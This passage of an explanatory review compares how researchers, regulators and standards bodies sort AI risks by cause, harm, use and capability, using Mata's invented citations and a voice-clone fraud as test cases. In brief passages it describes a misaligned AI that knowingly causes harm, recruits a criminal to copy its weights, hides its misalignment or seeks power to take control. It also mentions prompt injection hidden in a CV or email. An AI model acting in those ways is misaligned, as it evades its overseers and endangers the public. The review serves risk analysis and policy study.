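Critch and Russell believe their taxonomy reveals a kind of risk, type 1, that Yampolskiy's scheme has no good place for. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell argue that Yampolskiy's scheme doesn't fit such a case because it assumes that a system's creators share a single intention, and companies building systems for different purposes may not have one. They recommend that some institution monitor how these systems interact worldwide, since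 no single company may be able to notice the danger.

The tree also has a weak point that matters particularly for generative AI. Four of its five questions are about what the creators expected, intended or represented, but the person who misuses a chatbot usually did not create it. If a criminal uses an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack, the developer did not intend any harm, so a literal reading of the fourth question rules out criminal weaponization. Yet Critch and Russell include people who repurpose someone else's software under criminal weaponization. This fits the question only if a person who adapts a system counts as one of its creators.

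### Google DeepMind's four areas

The most detailed attempt to match causes to remedies comes from Google DeepMind, which builds generative AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm here means an event that significantly harms humanity, so a single car crash would not count.

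The first author is Rohin Shah, who had replied to Krueger two years earlier, and Allan Dafoe is also among the authors. They distinguish four areas of risk:

| Area | Definition | Key driver | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Train the model to pursue the right goals, and limit the damage if that fails |
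| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar pressures | New norms and institutions, designed for each risk |

A power cut could belong to any of Shah and colleagues' four categories. It is misuse if a hacker tells an AI to attack the grid. It is misalignment if the AI running the grid causes the cut despite knowing that its developer would not want it to. It is a mistake if the AI overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, which is Shah and colleagues' own example. The risk is structural if several electricity companies' AI systems each respond sensibly to a shortage but together overload the grid. This last definition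 keeps Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues group risks so that similar mitigations apply within each group. They therefore sort by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks. A hacker and a misaligned AI may cause identical power cuts, but the AI developer can check a customer's identity or close an account to stop the hacker, while it has to retrain or restrict its own model to stop the misaligned AI.

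They warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and do not form a categorization. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights to another computer, which combines misalignment with misuse. They recommend using the mitigations for both in such cases, though they think some combinations may need new ones.

Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment as acting against the developer's intent, so neither area covers a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose, which Yampolskiy thought was the most important danger. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is also hard to classify, because the user is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong.

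The border between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include a model with an "instinctive" bias and one whose training led it to believe that its developer is wrong, so a misaligned model need not be hiding anything. But an engineer who sees only a false answer cannot tell whether the model had information that it was false. Leaving aside the high threshold for harm, ChatGPT's fake decisions in *Mata* would be a mistake if it had no such information and misalignment if it did. Researchers might find out by examining the model's internal activity, but Shah and colleagues say that this cannot yet reliably reveal a misaligned model that is trying to look aligned.

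Their paper deals in detail only with misuse and misalignment. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often, because ordinary safety engineering has already made such harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each one needs its own solution and a single developer can do little about most of them. This is reasonable for a company planning its own research, and they acknowledge that governance is at least as important as the technical work. But if Krueger is right that most existential risk is structural, the plan leaves out most of that risk.

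### Do the categories lead to the right mitigation?

Whether someone is trying to cause harm affects which safety measures work. The commenter zeshen illustrated this with guns in a reply to Krueger's post. Better safety rules can prevent an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, better laws and security may prevent school shootings, and better international relations may prevent wars. Krueger allowed that the distinction might be useful "in some very limited contexts".

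Some measures address more than one category of risk, however. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access restrictions against both misuse and misalignment. A control that stops anyone from copying a model's weights is useful whether a thief or the model itself tries to copy them, and the company doesn't have to know which.

A measure can also reduce one risk while increasing another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that this may be true of alignment, the effort to make an AI try to do what its designers or users want. They are writing about a future AGI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work.

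They argue that a misaligned AGI would have a reason to seek power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and might take control from humanity. But people who controlled a powerful, aligned AGI could use it to seize power for themselves. They could not do that reliably with a misaligned one, because it would not carry out their plans, so successful alignment removes an obstacle to misuse.

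One objection to the idea that an AI would seek extreme power is that doing so has drawbacks and may be no more useful to the AI than having moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than humans, and that more resources always help achieve a goal without limits, such as maximizing pleasure. They describe their case as credible but not established, and say that settling it would require extensive empirical evidence.

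They also say the conflict is avoidable in principle, because developers could align a system without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques and their likely improvements plausibly do increase it. They suggest adding measures that do not depend on the system's goals alone, including robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance.

The strength of the conflict depends partly on whose wishes the system follows. Shah and colleagues list training a model to refuse harmful requests as one of their measures against misuse. A model that follows its developer's wishes in this way could resist a malicious user, so better alignment would reduce both risks. Such alignment would not protect against a malicious developer, or against someone who steals the model and retrains it.

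A developer who measures each category separately could miss the conflict. Suppose a new technique cuts the chance of a disaster from misalignment from 6% to 2% but raises the chance of one from misuse from 1% to 3%. The team working on misalignment would report a fall of four percentage points, but the total risk would fall by only about two. If the risk of misuse had risen to 6% instead, the total would have gone up, even though the technique worked as designed.

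The five schemes can send the same case to different remedies because each starts from a different question:

| Scheme | First question to answer | Possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | How did the system become dangerous, and was that before or after deployment? | Eight pathways: on purpose, by mistake, environment or independently, each at two stages |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Would the risk fall much if one person acted differently? | Accident, misuse, structure |
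| Hendrycks and colleagues | Does the danger come from intent, competition, an organization's failings or the AI itself? | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs |
| Critch and Russell | Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Six types, from diffusion of responsibility to state weaponization |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent? | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |

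## Why do discussion papers and regulators sort risks by cause?

Official documents use broader categories than the five research schemes and seldom explain the choice. The reason they state most clearly, which Google DeepMind also gives, is that risks with different causes need different controls. Broad causal categories have also helped governments decide which risks to discuss and which to leave to others.

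### An agenda for the 2023 summit

The UK government's *Frontier AI* came out in October 2023 as a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with a note that it was not government policy. The UK government put the risks under three headings:

| Heading | Topics include |
|---|---|
| Societal harms | Degradation of the information environment; labour market disruption; bias, fairness and representational harms |
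| Misuse risks | Dual-use science; cyber; disinformation and influence operations |
| Loss of control | People increasingly handing over control to AI systems |

Only the heading "misuse" names a cause. "Loss of control" names a result, which could follow from a flaw in training, a thief copying the model or people gradually delegating too much. "Societal harms" names who is harmed. The headings can therefore overlap. If a foreign government uses AI to spread thousands of false news stories, the influence operation is misuse, and the damage to the information environment is a societal harm.

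Sorting risks into categories helped the UK government set the agenda for the summit, which focused on misuse and loss of control. The government said these risks posed new challenges and urgently needed international discussion. Other bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were already working on other risks, and the government said it did not mean to minimise the wider societal ones. Leaving out a broad class of risks is probably easier than arguing about each one, though the government did not give that as a reason.

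### What the International AI Safety Report kept and dropped

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, appeared in February 2026 and sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

| Category | Sections |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
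| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Loss of control, which had its own heading in the UK paper, counts as a malfunction here, along with much more ordinary failures such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. The section on human autonomy covers people who trust AI output without checking it, and a small share of AI companion app users who show signs of growing loneliness.

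The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four when they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that scientific understanding is most limited there, and that other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI, consider the broader concerns. They do not claim that the four problems have become less serious.

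The three categories remained after the cut, but their contents changed. Any difference in the number of systemic risks between the two editions therefore reflects the report's scope as well as the state of AI.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks by their cause, as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They warn in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses the term differently, for risks from general-purpose AI models that could cause "large-scale harm". The Act's definition is based mainly on how large the harm could be.

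If a terrorist used a language model to help make a pathogen, Bengio and colleagues would call this malicious use, because the harm comes from one person's deliberate act. Under the EU's definition it can be a systemic risk, because an epidemic could harm a great many people. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical and biological weapons among its systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies all four as either malicious use or malfunctions.

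Both meanings differ slightly from structural risk, in which no single actor could have prevented the harm. If millions of people became lonelier because they used one company's companion app, the harm would result from widespread deployment, but the company could reduce it by changing the app.

### China's inherent, application and derivative risks

Chinese officials began with two causal classes and added a third a year later. The TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) comes from a national technical committee on cybersecurity, known as TC260. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. Its first framework lists 26 risks. Half are inherent in the technology and half come from its application:

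| Class | Subclass | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Unexplained decisions, bias, hallucination, adversarial attacks |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Backdoors, weak computing infrastructure, broken supply chains |
| Application | Cyberspace | Deepfakes that fool face recognition, staff typing secrets into a chatbot, cyberattacks |
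| Application | Real world | Errors in self-driving or diagnosis, crime, help with weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | Feeds that show people only what suits them, propaganda |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination, upheaval in employment and education, AI that escapes human control |

TC260 separates inherent risks from application risks roughly by where the problem arises, not by whether someone intended harm. A hacker who poisons a model's training data acts as deliberately as one who uses the finished model to write malware, but TC260 lists the first under inherent risks and the second under application risks. Where the problem arises does not explain every entry, because the inherent supply-chain risk includes foreign governments that restrict exports of chips and software.

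TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the new third class covers "derivative" risks from AI applications. These are the broader effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment, such as job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the class as a warning about potential systemic risks. This use of "systemic risks" is closer to Bengio and colleagues' than to the EU's.

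Much of the content of this class was already in version 1.0, which mentioned employment, education and discrimination but treated them as ethical risks of application. The environmental concerns do seem to be new. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives energy consumption and carbon emissions as examples of the more specific risks in version 2.0.

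Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is and on where and how widely people use it. TC260 therefore no longer relies on cause alone to decide how strictly to treat a risk.

### NIST's question and its footnote

In April 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft profile on generative AI to accompany its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The draft of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) listed 12 risks in alphabetical order, from information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to "value chain and component integration", which means trouble with parts and data from suppliers. NIST asked the public to comment by 2 June on whether to sort the risks by cause into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and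 ecosystem or societal risks.

The final text, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, kept a single alphabetical list. The three groups appear only in a footnote, as one way organizations could categorize the risks further. NIST says it derived them partly from the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Group in the footnote | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Confabulation; data privacy; harmful bias and homogenization; value chain and component integration; dangerous or violent recommendations |
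| Misuse by humans (malicious use) | CBRN information or capabilities; data privacy; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security |
| Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic risks) | Data privacy; environmental; intellectual property |

The 12 risks fill 14 places because data privacy is in all three groups. The draft's discussion of privacy suggests why. A model can memorize a phone number from its training data and reveal it, which is a technical failure. A person can use a model to work out someone's location or political leanings. Developers collect personal data from millions of public sources, usually without disclosing which ones, so people cannot find out whether a model was trained on their data. NIST adds that some risks span more than one group.

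"Human-AI configuration" is an odder fit under misuse. The final text defines it as people treating a system as if it were human, trusting it too much, avoiding it unreasonably or becoming emotionally entangled with it, none of which requires a wish to harm anyone. The draft's definition also included "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans", which would explain the placement. The footnote also uses the draft's name for dangerous or violent recommendations, although the final list renamed that risk to include hateful content. NIST may therefore have sorted the draft's list and not revisited every choice after editing the definitions.

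NIST gave causes a larger role in the main text than in the draft. It says risks can vary by stage of the AI lifecycle, scope (from a single model to a whole ecosystem), source and time scale. The draft mentioned all of these except source. NIST now explains that some risks come from a model's design, training or operation, while many come from human behaviour or from interactions between people and AI. In effect, it offered several ways to sort risks and let organizations choose among them.

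NIST doesn't explain in the final text why it rejected the three groups as headings. The overlap between them is a plausible reason, since a profile with three chapters would have had to discuss privacy three times or pick one chapter for it. NIST acknowledges that its labels are inconsistent, with some risks named after an outcome, some after an object and some after a source. For example, "environmental impacts" is an outcome, while "value chain and component integration" is a source.

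Confabulation, NIST's preferred word for hallucination, is also hard to classify. NIST treats it as a malfunction in the footnote, but in the main text calls it a natural result of how generative models are designed. A false sentence is therefore a malfunction only relative to what the developer or user wanted.

NIST had apparently not replaced the profile by mid-2026, when its *AI Risk Management Framework* website still listed the July 2024 edition and said that the agency was revising the parent framework. The White House had asked for some of that revision. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). If NIST later edited the profile the same way, the changes would probably affect information integrity, harmful bias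 and environmental impacts. Each group in the footnote includes one of these risks.

### The same risk in four documents

These documents use similar-sounding categories, but they often put the same risk in different ones:

| Risk | UK government, 2023 | TC260, 2024 | NIST footnote, 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Misuse | Application | Misuse | Malicious use |
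| Disinformation | Misuse, and partly societal harms | Application | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Bias | Societal harms | Inherent and application | Technical | Outside the scope |
| Job losses | Societal harms | Application | Not on the list | Systemic |
| Loss of control | Its own heading | Application | Not on the list | Malfunction |

The documents agree most on cyberattacks and disinformation, where someone plainly means to cause harm. They agree much less on bias and loss of control, which can come from the training data, the design, how people use a system, or all of these together.

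Overreliance is another example. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under systemic risks, while NIST's footnote puts it under misuse. The third categories of the two schemes share no topics. NIST's covers privacy, the environment and intellectual property, which closely match three of the four subjects that Bengio and colleagues dropped. Merging the schemes because both mention "systemic risks" would combine unrelated lists.

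### Sorting by component or stage

Financial regulators often use a narrower causal scheme, which sorts risks by the part of a system or organization that could cause trouble. In DP5/22, a 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority grouped the drivers of AI risk under data, models and governance. A problem can pass from one level to the next. For instance, unrepresentative loan records may produce a biased model, which becomes a governance problem if nobody at the bank is responsible for checking it.

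The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has a longer list. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) has 16 components for assessing how banks use AI, including data governance, privacy, outside vendors, cybersecurity, testing and human oversight. A summary table pairs components with examples of risks. The OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

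Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes last year's interest rate to a customer. An examiner could ask whether the bank gave it an old rate list, whether the vendor changed the model, and whether anyone was monitoring the answers. These questions lead the examiner to particular teams and records without having to classify the event as misuse or malfunction. Sorting risks by component is less useful for harms that no single bank causes, such as many banks selling the same asset because they use the same model.

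The sources of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice include a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and its access and reach, such as its tools and number of users. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous if it also tends to ignore instructions and can run programs on the internet. The code lists these sources separately from the systemic risks, so one source can contribute to several risks. Gipiškis and colleagues make a similar separation in their catalogue, which lists sources from development and training through to deployment, along with measures for managing them.

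### Causes in incident reports

An incident report, unlike a list of possible risks, has to state whether a model caused harm. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

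Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a patient as less urgent than he is. A nurse who could overrule the ranking follows it, and the patient dies. The software may have led to the death indirectly, even though the nurse made the final decision. To decide whether to report the death, the provider has to judge whether the software probably contributed, but not whether the main cause was the model, the nurse's trust in it or the hospital's staffing. The Act's test is therefore easier to apply than a taxonomy that demands one category, although people can still disagree about how distant an indirect cause can be.

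NIST is considering dividing its incident-response guidance by cause. In November 2026 it published a report on a workshop held that May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its existing guide to computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover the other harms. NIST also plans separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their intended task during training or evaluation.

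This division puts misuse and malfunction together, although most other official schemes separate them. It makes sense for incident responders, because a system can be technically secure and still cause harm through a wrong answer or an unsafe decision. A security team that looks only for intruders would miss such harm. Prompt injection would be awkward to place, however, because an attacker who hides an instruction in an email is attacking the AI system, but the damage comes from the system doing something its operator did not intend.

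### Four possible reasons

TC260 explicitly aims to match controls to the sources of risk. It identifies risks from two perspectives, the technology and its application, and proposes "tailored preventive measures". Its chapter on technical measures lists separate measures for each of the seven subclasses.

The measures match the risks less closely within each subclass. The cyberspace risks include criminals who use AI for attacks and employees who type secrets into chatbots, but the two measures under that heading protect the model from tampering and control what it outputs about sensitive data. Some measures are also listed under a different class from the risk they would reduce. For example, TC260 treats help with nuclear or biological weapons as an application risk, but it lists one remedy, keeping sensitive information about such weapons out of the training data, among the measures for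 inherent risks.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives this explanation less support. Bengio and colleagues organize its chapter on risk management around company practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and society's ability to recover from harm, rather than around the three categories. NIST does write that measures against model or system risks may differ from those against risks to a whole ecosystem, but this distinguishes risks by scope, and either kind could come from misuse or malfunction.

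None of these documents gives assigning responsibility as the reason for its causal categories. TC260 comes closest, because it insists that developers, service providers and users each take responsibility for safety. But it organized its 2024 guidelines by type of party, separately from the risk classes, and SESEC reports that version 2.0 replaced them with guidelines for each stage of the lifecycle. The categories also don't reliably show who is responsible. Readers may blame users for misuse, developers for malfunctions and governments for systemic risks, but a developer can do a lot to prevent misuse, for instance by testing whether its model helps malicious users, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o release.

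Causal categories might also leave room for harms that nobody has seen yet. A new kind of failure can go under "malfunction" even if nobody predicted it, whereas a list of known harms would need a new entry. Bengio and colleagues worry about acting too late when evidence is thin, and they discuss loss of control even though they say current systems lack the capabilities for it. But they give the worry about acting too late as a reason to study emerging risks, and do not connect it to their three categories. NIST, by contrast, limited its profile to risks with existing evidence and promised to add others in later editions. China's experience is mixed. TC260 included uncontrollable AI in its first framework, but only among "ethical" risks, and it created the derivative class a year later.

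The remaining possibility is that causal categories fit the standards organizations already use. Plenty of evidence shows that officials want such a fit. TC260 bases its framework on "the notion of risk management", the OCC includes extensions to banks' existing model controls, and NIST says it will keep its AI framework in line with international standards. In its guidance, ISO also asks organizations to look for risk sources. However, an organization can identify the source of every risk without using sources as its headings. NIST wrote its generative AI profile to fit its own risk management framework, yet kept the list of risks in alphabetical order.

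## What do other ways of sorting risks put first?

Two cases show how much a classification depends on whether it sorts risks by cause or by something else. The first is *Mata*, in which ChatGPT invented court decisions. The second is a hypothetical fraud, in which a criminal copies a company director's voice from a recorded speech, phones an accounts clerk and persuades her to transfer £40,000. A causal taxonomy separates the two because ChatGPT malfunctioned in *Mata*, though the lawyers' carelessness also mattered, while the criminal misused a voice generator that worked properly.

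### Harm

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and environmental harms. They worked at DeepMind and wanted to help research groups decide what to study and fix. For each area they describe a mechanism and the harms it can cause. Misinformation arises because a model gives high probabilities to false statements, which can deceive people or cause them material harm. One of their examples is bad legal advice, so *Mata* fits in this area.

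The voice fraud fits under malicious uses, which include impersonation scams. But malicious use is a cause, not a harm. A list sorted strictly by harm would group the company's £40,000 loss with other financial losses, including those of people who followed bad legal advice. "Human-computer interaction" isn't a harm either, since it names a type of product.

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) renamed two of the areas but kept the 21 risks. Both versions label each risk as observed or anticipated. Slattery and colleagues, who based their domain taxonomy on the 2022 version, note that it labels harm from false information in medicine or law as observed and fraud as anticipated. These labels describe the evidence at the time, and Weidinger and colleagues expected to see more of the anticipated risks occur. Both versions leave out risks that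 depend on combining language with other media, so they cover a cloned voice only by analogy.

The 2021 paper also weakens the main official argument for sorting by cause, which is that different causes need different controls. Weidinger and colleagues agree that a risk's origin can suggest a remedy, but warn that one applied at a later stage may be easier. To stop a model leaking phone numbers, for example, the developer could remove them from the training data, use a training method that limits what the model memorizes, or restrict who can use the model.

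A list of harms can hide who could have prevented them. Filing *Mata* under misinformation, for example, draws attention to the model and away from the lawyers. A team also may not be able to fix each harm separately, even if each has its own heading. Some methods for reducing toxic language make models work less well for marginalized groups, so reducing one harm in the first area can worsen another.

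### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, kept a list of six harm areas and added a second classification with three layers, based on what a tester examines. At the capability layer, testers examine the model and its components in isolation. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system. At the systemic impact layer, they study the system's effects on society, the economy and the environment.

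For *Mata*, a capability test would measure how often a model invents court decisions. A study of human interaction would measure how often lawyers believe them, and a study of systemic impact might examine whether fake decisions are slowing the courts or reducing trust in them. For the voice fraud, the corresponding questions are how convincing the copied voice is, whether employees act on it, and whether people stop trusting phone calls. The capability test is not enough by itself, because a model that often invents decisions may do little harm in a firm that checks every citation.

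The researchers also collected the evaluations of generative systems that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and 75% tested text. They found only four for audio and none for video. Representation harms, such as stereotyping, were among the most studied, but 60 of the 83 evaluations of them covered only text.

A company choosing tests could use the layers to notice that it has studied its model but not its customers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) still uses the same three layers. The layers do not show whether someone meant to cause harm, because misuse and malfunction both need testing at every layer.

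### The people, organizations and ecosystems affected

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework groups potential harms by who or what suffers them. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, groups and society. Harm to an organization includes lost money and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes harm to interconnected systems, such as global finance and supply chains, and to the natural environment.

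The framework is for organizations that build or use AI, which might otherwise count only their own losses. Schwartz's firm could have recorded *Mata* as a $5,000 penalty, but under NIST's headings it would also have had to count the harm to its client, the court and others. In the voice fraud, the company loses money, and the clerk and the director may both suffer personally. Both cases therefore involve harm to people and to organizations.

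No one can work out what to repair from these headings alone, because organizations that all lost money can need different rules. The accounts department needs a rule requiring staff to confirm large transfers by calling back on a known number, and the law firm needs one requiring someone to read every cited decision.

Similar schemes can draw the boundaries differently. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels, as NIST does, but a failure of the financial system, which NIST would put under ecosystems, would not fit well under biospheric impacts.

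### The use

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as using manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and disclosure duties on chatbots and deepfakes. It imposes few or no duties on most other systems.

According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

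Sorting by use lets a regulator decide, before anyone is harmed, which systems need checks. It can also put the same software in different tiers. Under the Act, systems intended to help judges research and interpret the law are high-risk, but systems that help lawyers do so are not. A research tool that invented *Varghese* would have been in the high-risk tier if a court had bought it, while Schwartz's chatbot, which invented the same case, would not.

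A provider must therefore know what its system is for, which is hard when the system can write poems, medical advice and computer code. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models partly for this reason.

### Capability

Those separate rules sort models by capability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates the number as

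C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as many tokens would take it above.

A developer can do this calculation before the model exists. But the result measures the computation used in training, and two models with the same total can differ in ability if one learned from better data. The threshold is also partly arbitrary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one ten times as high.

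Leading developers also use their own frameworks to decide how to release a model, based on tests of dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That rating restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities, which Axios reported would go only to a small group of testers.

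A company can change what it promises to do at a threshold, though. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Capability thresholds can miss ordinary harms. ChatGPT invented court decisions because it lacked a capability, and copying a voice well enough to fool a clerk is far less dangerous than helping to make a pathogen. Neither would be likely to cross a threshold that a developer set for catastrophic harm.

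### Content and prohibited uses

Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the classification in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* from eight government policies and 16 company policies. They read the documents line by line, extracted every risk mentioned and grouped similar ones. This gave them 314 specific categories in 45 groups, which they combined into 16 larger groups and then into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Most of the categories describe content that a model should not produce or purposes that people should not use it for. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety benchmark based on this scheme.

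The detail reveals disagreements that broad headings hide. Every company policy prohibits harassment, for example, but Zeng and colleagues divide harassment into 11 types, and no company names more than six. The total of 314 categories is less informative. For privacy and discrimination, they counted each combination of an activity with a type of data or a protected characteristic as a separate category. This produced 132 categories, or 42% of the total, so the total would have been much lower if they had listed each activity only once.

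They classify advice in heavily regulated industries, including law, as operational misuse, which is part of system and operational risks. *Mata* fits there better than under any kind of harmful content. The voice fraud belongs under societal risks, which include deception and economic harm.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that tests whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate and specialized advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category. Other AI models judge the answers, and the chatbot gets a grade from Poor to Excellent. A company can use this grade when choosing a product.

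The judges check legal advice only for a suitable disclaimer, not for accuracy. An answer to Schwartz's question that cited six invented decisions could therefore pass with a disclaimer, while a correct answer without one would fail. *Varghese* might still fail as defamation because it attributed a nonsensical opinion to real judges, but only if a judge of the test decided that it would damage the real judges' reputations.

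AILuminate version 1.0 tests only text, so it can check whether a chatbot writes a script for the fraud but not whether a voice generator copies the director's voice. Ghosh and colleagues warn that they did not design the categories to measure the risk of actual harm. An answer counts as unacceptable whether or not anyone would act on it.

### Separating the risks from their sources

The discussion of systemic risk in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, a non-binding explanatory passage, mixes harms such as major accidents with contributing factors such as misuse, poor reliability and access to tools. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) lists risks and their sources separately, based on 86 documents selected from an initial 1,781 in a search of academic databases. Its 13 categories of risk include damage to democracy, the economy and the environment. Its 50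 sources include biased training data, competition between companies and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

They wanted to help policymakers set priorities. Reducing excessive trust in AI, for example, might prevent harm in both medicine and finance. But the lists don't show which sources lead to which risks, so policymakers still have to work that out.

The separation between risks and sources is also incomplete. "Governance", meaning failures of regulation and oversight, is one of the 13 risks, while "rapid development outpacing regulation" is one of the sources. Deepfakes are listed under a source called "limitations in model generative accuracy", although a convincing fake requires an accurate model. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review and do not judge how plausible any of the risks are.

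### Two cases under every scheme

The table classifies the two cases under each scheme. Some of the entries are judgement calls, especially those for the AI Act.

| Scheme | Invented citations | Cloned voice | Same category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal taxonomy | Malfunction, with careless use | Misuse | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues, harm areas | Misinformation | Malicious uses | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues, evaluation layers | All three | All three | Yes |
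| NIST, affected party | People and organizations | People and organizations | Yes |
| EU AI Act, use | Not high-risk when a lawyer uses the tool | Deepfake disclosure duty; the ban on deceptive techniques may also apply | No |
| EU AI Act, computing power | Depends on the model's training | Depends on the model's training | Not decided by the case |
| Developers' frameworks | Probably below every threshold | Probably below every threshold | Yes |
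| Zeng and colleagues | System and operational risks | Societal risks | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Specialized advice, possibly defamation | Not tested; a written script would come under nonviolent crimes | No |
| Uuk and colleagues, risks | Information, if widespread | Information, if widespread | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues, sources | Inability to generate accurate information; excessive trust | Ability to persuade; difficulty of detecting fakes | No |

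Several schemes group these cases together although their causes differ. This helps a court or company work out who needs compensation, since victims may need it whether or not anyone intended the harm. It is less useful to an engineer, because a more truthful language model would have helped Schwartz, while a more accurate voice generator would help the criminal.

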